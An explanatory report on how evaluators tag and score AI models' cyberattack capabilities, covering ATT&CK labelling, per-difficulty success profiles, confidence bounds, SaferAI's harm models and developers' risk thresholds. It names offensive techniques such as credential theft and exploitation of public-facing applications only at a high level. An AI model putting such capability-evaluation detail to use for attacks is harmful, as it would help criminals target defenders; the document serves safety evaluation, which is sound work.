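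People agree more when they label the same text. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), trained annotators decided which techniques each sentence of a threat report described. They followed a written guideline that addressed common sources of disagreement. Their kappa was 0.76 before anyone resolved the differences, versus 0.67 in the study by Das and colleagues.

The higher figure doesn't prove that the guideline helped, because the studies measured different things. Annotators in *CTI2TTP* decided whether each technique was present, while those in the study by Das and colleagues rated the correctness of existing labels on a three-point scale. Seeing a proposed label may also make people more likely to accept it, so agreement might have been lower if the annotators in the Das study had assigned the labels themselves.

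Exploitation tasks based on CVEs are also hard to tag, because a CVE describes a flaw, while an ATT&CK technique describes what an attacker does. According to *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), even expert analysts disagree about how to match them. A task's designer can choose a label more easily, because the starting access and the success criterion show what the attacker is meant to do with the flaw. A task that uses a web server flaw might need the T1190 label if the model starts outside the network, and T1068 if it starts with an ordinary account on the server and has to gain more control.

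An evaluator could check the reliability of a task record by having two people fill it in separately for about 30 tasks. They would probably agree on most of the conditions, such as whether Credential Guard was on, because these are matters of fact. They are more likely to disagree about the implementation, where one person might see two behaviours and the other a single behaviour with an unimportant variation.

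### The cost of finer tags

Finer tags require more evidence as well as more work. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), which tested automatic labelling of computer activity, reports that sub-techniques are inherently more ambiguous than techniques. An evaluator may be able to tell from a log that someone stole credentials, but not which form of theft they used. Implementations divide behaviour even further, so an evaluator needs detailed logs of each run to identify them.

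Tagging also requires scarce expertise. One specialist assigned all the ATT&CK labels in *AnnoCTR* (2024), a collection of threat reports, because the job required detailed knowledge of both security and ATT&CK. Relying on one person saves money and may make the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show which labels another expert would dispute.

NetSPI calls comprehensive tracking of procedures a "herculean effort". ATT&CK had 188 techniques and 379 sub-techniques when NetSPI wrote this, and has grown since. A procedure can also fall under several techniques and tactics. In one of NetSPI's examples, a single change to a Windows setting falls under two techniques and three tactics.

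Language models can reduce the labour of tagging, as MITRE's catalogue shows, but their labels need checking. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automatic methods on reports about three large attacks. It measured them by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the correct techniques and adds few wrong ones. The best F1 score was 78.6% for the SolarWinds attack and 54.9% for XZ Utils. In up to a third of the errors, the methods confused techniques with similar descriptions.

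In that study, every method that had a generative language model write the labels used a small version of Llama 3.1 from 2024, so current models may do much better. They could still struggle where categories overlap. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used language models to map collections of network traffic to ATT&CK techniques, and excluded 12 techniques, 17.6% of its starting list, because of irreconcilable disagreements.

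Identifying what happened in a single run may be easier than labelling a report, because the model judging the run can see every command. In ExploitGym, AI judges nearly always agreed with human experts about which flaw a model had exploited, which suggests that AI judges can do this. An evaluator could use a similar method to identify implementations and have experts check a sample.

Building enough tasks takes far more work than tagging them. A technique with eight implementations, three levels of starting information and three kinds of defence has 72 possible combinations. Testing one model ten times on each would take 720 runs for a single technique. Many combinations would also add little information, such as the four ways to create a scheduled task on an unprotected computer.

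Evaluators can avoid most of this work by building a new version of a task only when they expect the change to affect its difficulty. That probably means varying the defences first for LSASS theft and the starting information first for exploitation. They can still tag the implementation in every run and create separate tasks later if the success rates differ.

It isn't clear how much detail other users of ATT&CK want. A survey by FAU, a German university, asks practitioners how specific a label needs to be for their work and whether notes about ambiguous techniques would help. An incident responder may need only the technique, while someone comparing two AI models needs enough detail to know whether both models faced the same obstacles.

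Tags also need maintenance, because MITRE keeps changing the catalogue. It can split a technique, replace it or add sub-techniques to it. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* recommends recording the ATT&CK release, keeping the original numbers and having someone review each change, since automatically replacing an old number with a new one can change what the label means. The same care is sensible for implementations. If MITRE later divides an implementation into two, an evaluator who kept the logs can check which one the model used.

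## Reporting one technique's results by difficulty

Suppose an evaluator has ten tasks labeled T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application. Six supply a working public exploit, three give only a description of the flaw, and one gives only the target's address. A model solves the six tasks that supply an exploit and fails the other four, so it scores 60%.

The evaluator then adds ten more tasks with public exploits, perhaps because they are the easiest to build, and the model solves them all. Its score rises to 80%, although its abilities haven't changed. If the evaluator had instead added ten tasks that gave only an address, and the model had failed them all, the score would have fallen to 30%.

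A difficulty profile prevents this error by listing the results at each level:

| Starting information | Original ten tasks | After adding ten easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working public exploit | 6 of 6 | 16 of 16 |
| Description only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Target only | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Average over all tasks | 60% | 80% |

The extra tasks change only the first row. They strengthen the evidence that the model can use a public exploit but provide no evidence about whether it can work without one.

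The levels can also come from human solving times or from expert ratings such as SOLVE+ scores. For T1003.001, the levels might be an unprotected computer, one with EDR that alerts, and one with EDR that blocks. The other conditions in the task record should stay the same across levels, or at least vary in the same way at each level.

The evaluator can then make a claim that readers can check: "With one attempt per task on unprotected targets, the model solved all 16 T1190 tasks that supplied a public exploit and none of the four that didn't."

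*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 55% on 37 of Cybench's CTF tasks. It scored about 99% on tasks with first-solve times under 21 minutes, 50% on those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% on longer ones. A reader who saw only the 55% might expect the model to solve about half of the hardest tasks, rather than 14%. Cybench mixes many techniques, so these results don't show how performance varies with difficulty within any one of them.

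### How many tasks each level needs

In the invented example, the model failed all three tasks that provided only a description. This is weak evidence that it can't do such tasks, because a model that solves 40% of them would fail three in a row about one time in five.

If a model's true success rate at a level is *p*, it fails *n* independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

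*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tasks, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

After five failures in five tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Lowering that upper bound to under 10% takes 29 failures in 29 tasks.

The same arithmetic applies when a model solves every task. Solving six of six tasks gives a lower bound of 61% on its success rate, and solving 16 of 16 gives 83%. To show that a model succeeds more than 90% of the time, an evaluator needs 29 successes in 29 tasks, or 45 in 46 if it fails once. Success rates near 50% are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81% for a model that solves five of ten tasks, and about 31% to 69% for one that solves 15 of 30.

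The number of tasks needed at each difficulty level depends on the decision the results will inform. Five tasks are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, since a model with a 10% success rate would solve three or more of the five less than 1% of the time. They are too few, however, to show that a model can't solve tasks at that level.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model attempts five tasks six times each and fails every time. If the 30 attempts were equivalent to 30 independent tasks, the upper bound on its success rate would be 9.5%. But if the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats provide no more information about other tasks, and the bound stays at 45%. METR's software tasks were closer to the second case, because most sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed.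 Ten tasks built around the same web application may be nearly as repetitive, so an evaluator should vary the targets and the types of flaw within each level.

Repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves a task, which matters if an attacker can retry. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. On a monitored network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders. A profile should therefore give both the average success rate per attempt and the share of tasks the model solved at least once, along with the number of attempts per task.

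### Choosing a summary

Decision-makers often want one number or verdict, but different summaries of the same profiles can rank two models in opposite orders. The table below shows invented results for two models on 30 tasks at each difficulty level. The weighted average assumes that 90% of real attacks use a public exploit, 9% start from a description and 1% start with only the target.

| | Model A | Model B |
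|---|---|---|
| Working public exploit | 29 of 30 (97%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Description only | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Target only | 1 of 30 (3%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Simple average | 43% | 57% |
| Hardest level with at least 50% success | Working exploit | Description only |
| Hardest level with at least 90% success | Working exploit | None |
| Average weighted by use in real attacks | 90% | 78% |
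| Success on a target with no published flaw | 3% | 30% |

Model A would be more useful to a criminal who uses public exploits, while Model B would be more dangerous to a company that installs every patch promptly.

The hardest level a model passes reliably is a good summary for tracking how its abilities develop, because extra easy tasks can't raise it. However, it depends on how "reliably" is defined. A 90% threshold makes sense if the model has to complete many steps without human help. A much lower threshold is better for warning of a severe attack, because an attacker may need only one success and have time for many attempts. The summary also assumes that a model that passes a hard level can pass the easier ones, which readers can check only if the evaluator publishes the results for every level.

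An average weighted by real use is better for estimating how much a model could help with common crime. Murray and colleagues cite several sources suggesting that most of the weight should go to easy procedures. The security company Recorded Future found that when many ransomware groups target the same flaw, it is almost always one they can exploit with very little code. Of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, Qualys, another security company, counted over 7,000 with proof-of-concept code but only 206 (0.77% of the total) with exploit code ready for use in attacks. A random sample of CVEs would therefore contain very few of the flaws that are easiest for criminals to use.

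But these weights describe past attacks. If AI makes it easier to find unknown flaws, attackers may do so more often, and an average based on the old weights would underestimate the danger. Records of past attacks are also incomplete, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims don't detect or report every attack.

Even a common procedure may not be what limits attackers. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) suggest that writing emails probably wasn't the main constraint on phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and a separate group recorded a sudden drop that year after a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note, however, that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI. A high weighted score therefore doesn't prove that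 a model would increase the number of attacks.

The result at the difficulty level of a particular target is the best summary for an organisation that wants to know its own exposure. It also suits many AI developers' safety thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. One version of OpenAI's "High" threshold covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". One of Meta's covers automatically finding and exploiting flaws that expert teams would take an average of a month or more to find in popular, well-protected software. A model's success with public exploits against unpatched software is almost no evidence of whether it has crossed either threshold. The evaluator still has to turn a phrase such as "reasonably hardened" into specific test conditions, and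 should publish them with the result.

### One workable procedure

An attacker who can choose both the method and the target needs only one procedure that works. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time with one procedure, 40% with another and 5% with a third. On a target where all three are possible, the attacker will choose the first. On a target where a patch or an EDR product rules out the two easier procedures, the chance of success is 5%. The average of the three rates, 47%, is far from the chance of success on either target.

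SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, builds this kind of choice into its models of cyber risk. Murray and colleagues describe nine of these models, each for a particular type of attacker, target and attack. They divide each attack into ATT&CK tactics and include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack.

They then use four rules to decide whether to split a tactic into techniques. A split is useful if AI helps with the techniques to different degrees, and it should include only techniques essential to the scenario. They don't split a tactic if it is too uncertain how the attacker would proceed, as it often is with nation states. They also don't split a tactic if attackers nearly always succeed at it, because the extra detail would barely change the result.

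After a split, they combine the techniques in one of three ways. The percentages below are for two hypothetical, independent techniques with success rates of 90% and 30%.

| Rule | Meaning | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker has to succeed at both | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |
| OR | One success is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.27 = 93% |
| CHOICE | One success is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 90% if the attacker picks the better technique |

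Under CHOICE, an attacker who picked at random would succeed 60% of the time, the simple average of the two rates. Using a simple average therefore assumes that attackers choose their methods at random. The OR figure may be too high in practice, because one defence can block both techniques, or the model may lack a skill that both require.

The same rules can apply to procedures within a technique. CHOICE suits stealing credentials from a closely monitored computer, where one failed attempt may end the attack. OR suits an unmonitored computer, where the attacker can keep trying. AND applies when the attacker has to find a flaw, trigger it and turn it into access.

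The rules for splitting also show when a technique needs a full profile. One of SaferAI's models covers ransomware groups that attack small and medium-sized companies through published flaws the companies haven't patched. Another covers a state-backed group that breaks into a large electricity company through an undisclosed flaw in its remote-access system. An evaluator could label both break-ins T1190, but the most important result for the ransomware model is success with a public exploit, while for the electricity model it is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Murray and colleagues give Initial Access a single probability in the ransomware model, which is reasonable because the scenario already limits the attacker to one part of T1190.

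### From benchmark difficulty to an estimate of harm

Each of SaferAI's models estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each tactic, given that the attacker has completed the previous one.

In the small-company ransomware model, the most likely value for Initial Access without AI is 60%, with a plausible range of 25% to 90%. Multiplying the most likely values for all the tactics, up to the encryption of the victim's files, gives about 6.4%. This figure is rough because Murray and colleagues sample from the full range of each estimate instead, but it shows how much one technique can matter. If AI raised Initial Access to 90% and changed nothing else, the product would rise to about 9.6%. Even perfect success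 at T1190 would raise it only to about 10.7%, because the attacker could still fail at later steps. AI could also increase harm through the other factors, for example by letting each group attempt more attacks.

The model accounts for a benchmark's difficulty through the hardest task that the AI can solve. For Initial Access, Murray and colleagues use BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. They showed nine security experts five of its tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts assumed that an AI could solve it and every easier one, and estimated the attacker's chance of success with that AI's help. The experts expected almost no benefit from an AI that could solve only the easiest tasks, then a sharp rise, and then little further change. An average benchmark score would not show where the rise begins.

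Murray and colleagues assume that an AI that can solve one task can also solve every easier one, but the real results they used don't fit this assumption. They ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. OpenAI's Codex, using the o3 model, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, with up to three attempts at each. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would take the total above 113. Codex had solved two of those 14 tasks, as well as three much harder ones.

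Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is imperfect. Reducing an uneven set of results to a single point on a scale makes the experts' work manageable but loses the difficulty profile. Researchers could instead ask the experts about a few typical profiles, such as "solves nearly all tasks with a public exploit and a third of those with only a description".

A profile for one technique would also help where tasks differ in relevance. When the experts discussed Initial Access, some thought that success on a task about web server software might indicate more help for the attacker than success on harder tasks that had less to do with breaking in. The experts also found it hard to give one average for lateral movement, because an attacker can achieve it by deceiving employees or by exploiting a flaw. AI with weak technical skills might still help with deception, but it would need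 strong ones to help with exploitation.

The estimates of harm are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of the nine risk models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate experts for the others. For the one model that both assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes over ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates. The risk models also don't include defenders' responses to AI, and the benchmark results date from 2025. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter and where better test results would help.

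### Objections to detailed profiles

The most obvious objection is the amount of work involved. Using 29 tasks at each of three levels would require 87 tasks for one technique and nearly 20,000 for all 227 enterprise techniques. Expert judgement also takes a lot of time. For the ransomware model, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, and Murray and colleagues say the full process takes weeks or months.

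But few techniques need that much detail. SaferAI's researchers saved effort by not asking for new estimates where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. An evaluator could similarly skip a full profile for listing the accounts on a computer and concentrate on techniques that hold attackers back. It also makes sense to start with five tasks per level and add more only where the result could change a decision. The evaluator should decide in advance when to add tasks, to avoid stopping as soon as the results look convenient.

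The hardest level often matters most for safety, but it usually has the fewest tasks because they take the most skill to build. One success in five such tasks proves that the model can sometimes work at that level, but the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 1%. Fitting a curve through all the levels, as time-horizon methods do, makes the estimate look more precise, but much of that precision comes from the curve's assumed shape.

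With so few tasks, it is best to publish the counts and bounds, and to avoid writing "the model cannot do this" after a handful of failures. The evaluator can also score the stages of each hard task separately, because a model that finds the flaw in four of five tasks but never uses it to gain access is closer to success than one that finds nothing. A simple average also suffers from having few hard tasks, but the problem is harder to see because they are combined with many easy ones.

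Another objection is that methods of measuring difficulty disagree, so a task's level may depend on the method. Murray and colleagues found that the rewards paid for BountyBench's flaws didn't reliably match their difficulty, so they combined four rankings by language models and had a human expert check part of the result. Even then, language models acting as experts sometimes predicted less benefit from an AI that could solve a harder task. The predicted benefit shouldn't fall, because these models were told that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks, so the ranking may have been wrong.

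An evaluator can avoid some of this disagreement by creating levels from versions of the same task, for example with and without a working exploit. These versions usually have a clear order, provided that the model has to use the intended flaw. For unrelated tasks, it helps to calculate the profile once using human times and once using expert ratings. If both profiles show the model solving nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, disagreement about the middle levels makes little difference. If the conclusion depends on the method, the evaluator should report both profiles or merge the disputed levels.

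Publishing a detailed profile could also help attackers, which is a good reason to keep some details private. If a table showed that a certain model usually steals credentials without triggering a named EDR product, attackers would know to use that model and target that product's customers. They could find this out by running their own tests, but that takes time and skill.

Security concerns aren't a good reason to publish only an average. General difficulty levels, task counts and success rates reveal much less than the tasks themselves, product names or the procedures that worked. The evaluator can publish the general results and give the details to the security vendor, the AI developer and an independent reviewer. Murray and colleagues publish their estimates so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, and outsiders need similar detail to challenge a claim that a model is safe.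 If a result reveals a serious weakness in a product, the evaluator can delay publishing it until the vendor has fixed the weakness.

Technique counts are still useful for checking what a set of tests covers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda took 100 questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant and mapped them to ATT&CK's tactics. Their table shows 23 questions related to Defense Evasion, 16 to Credential Access, and none to Initial Access or Lateral Movement. A reader can see without any difficulty levels that the questions don't test how well an assistant could help someone break into a network or spread through it.

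Counts also help people compare tests with reports of real attacks and decide what to build next. People can use them to track progress on an unchanged set of tasks, as long as readers don't treat a higher count as evidence that the model can do harder tasks.
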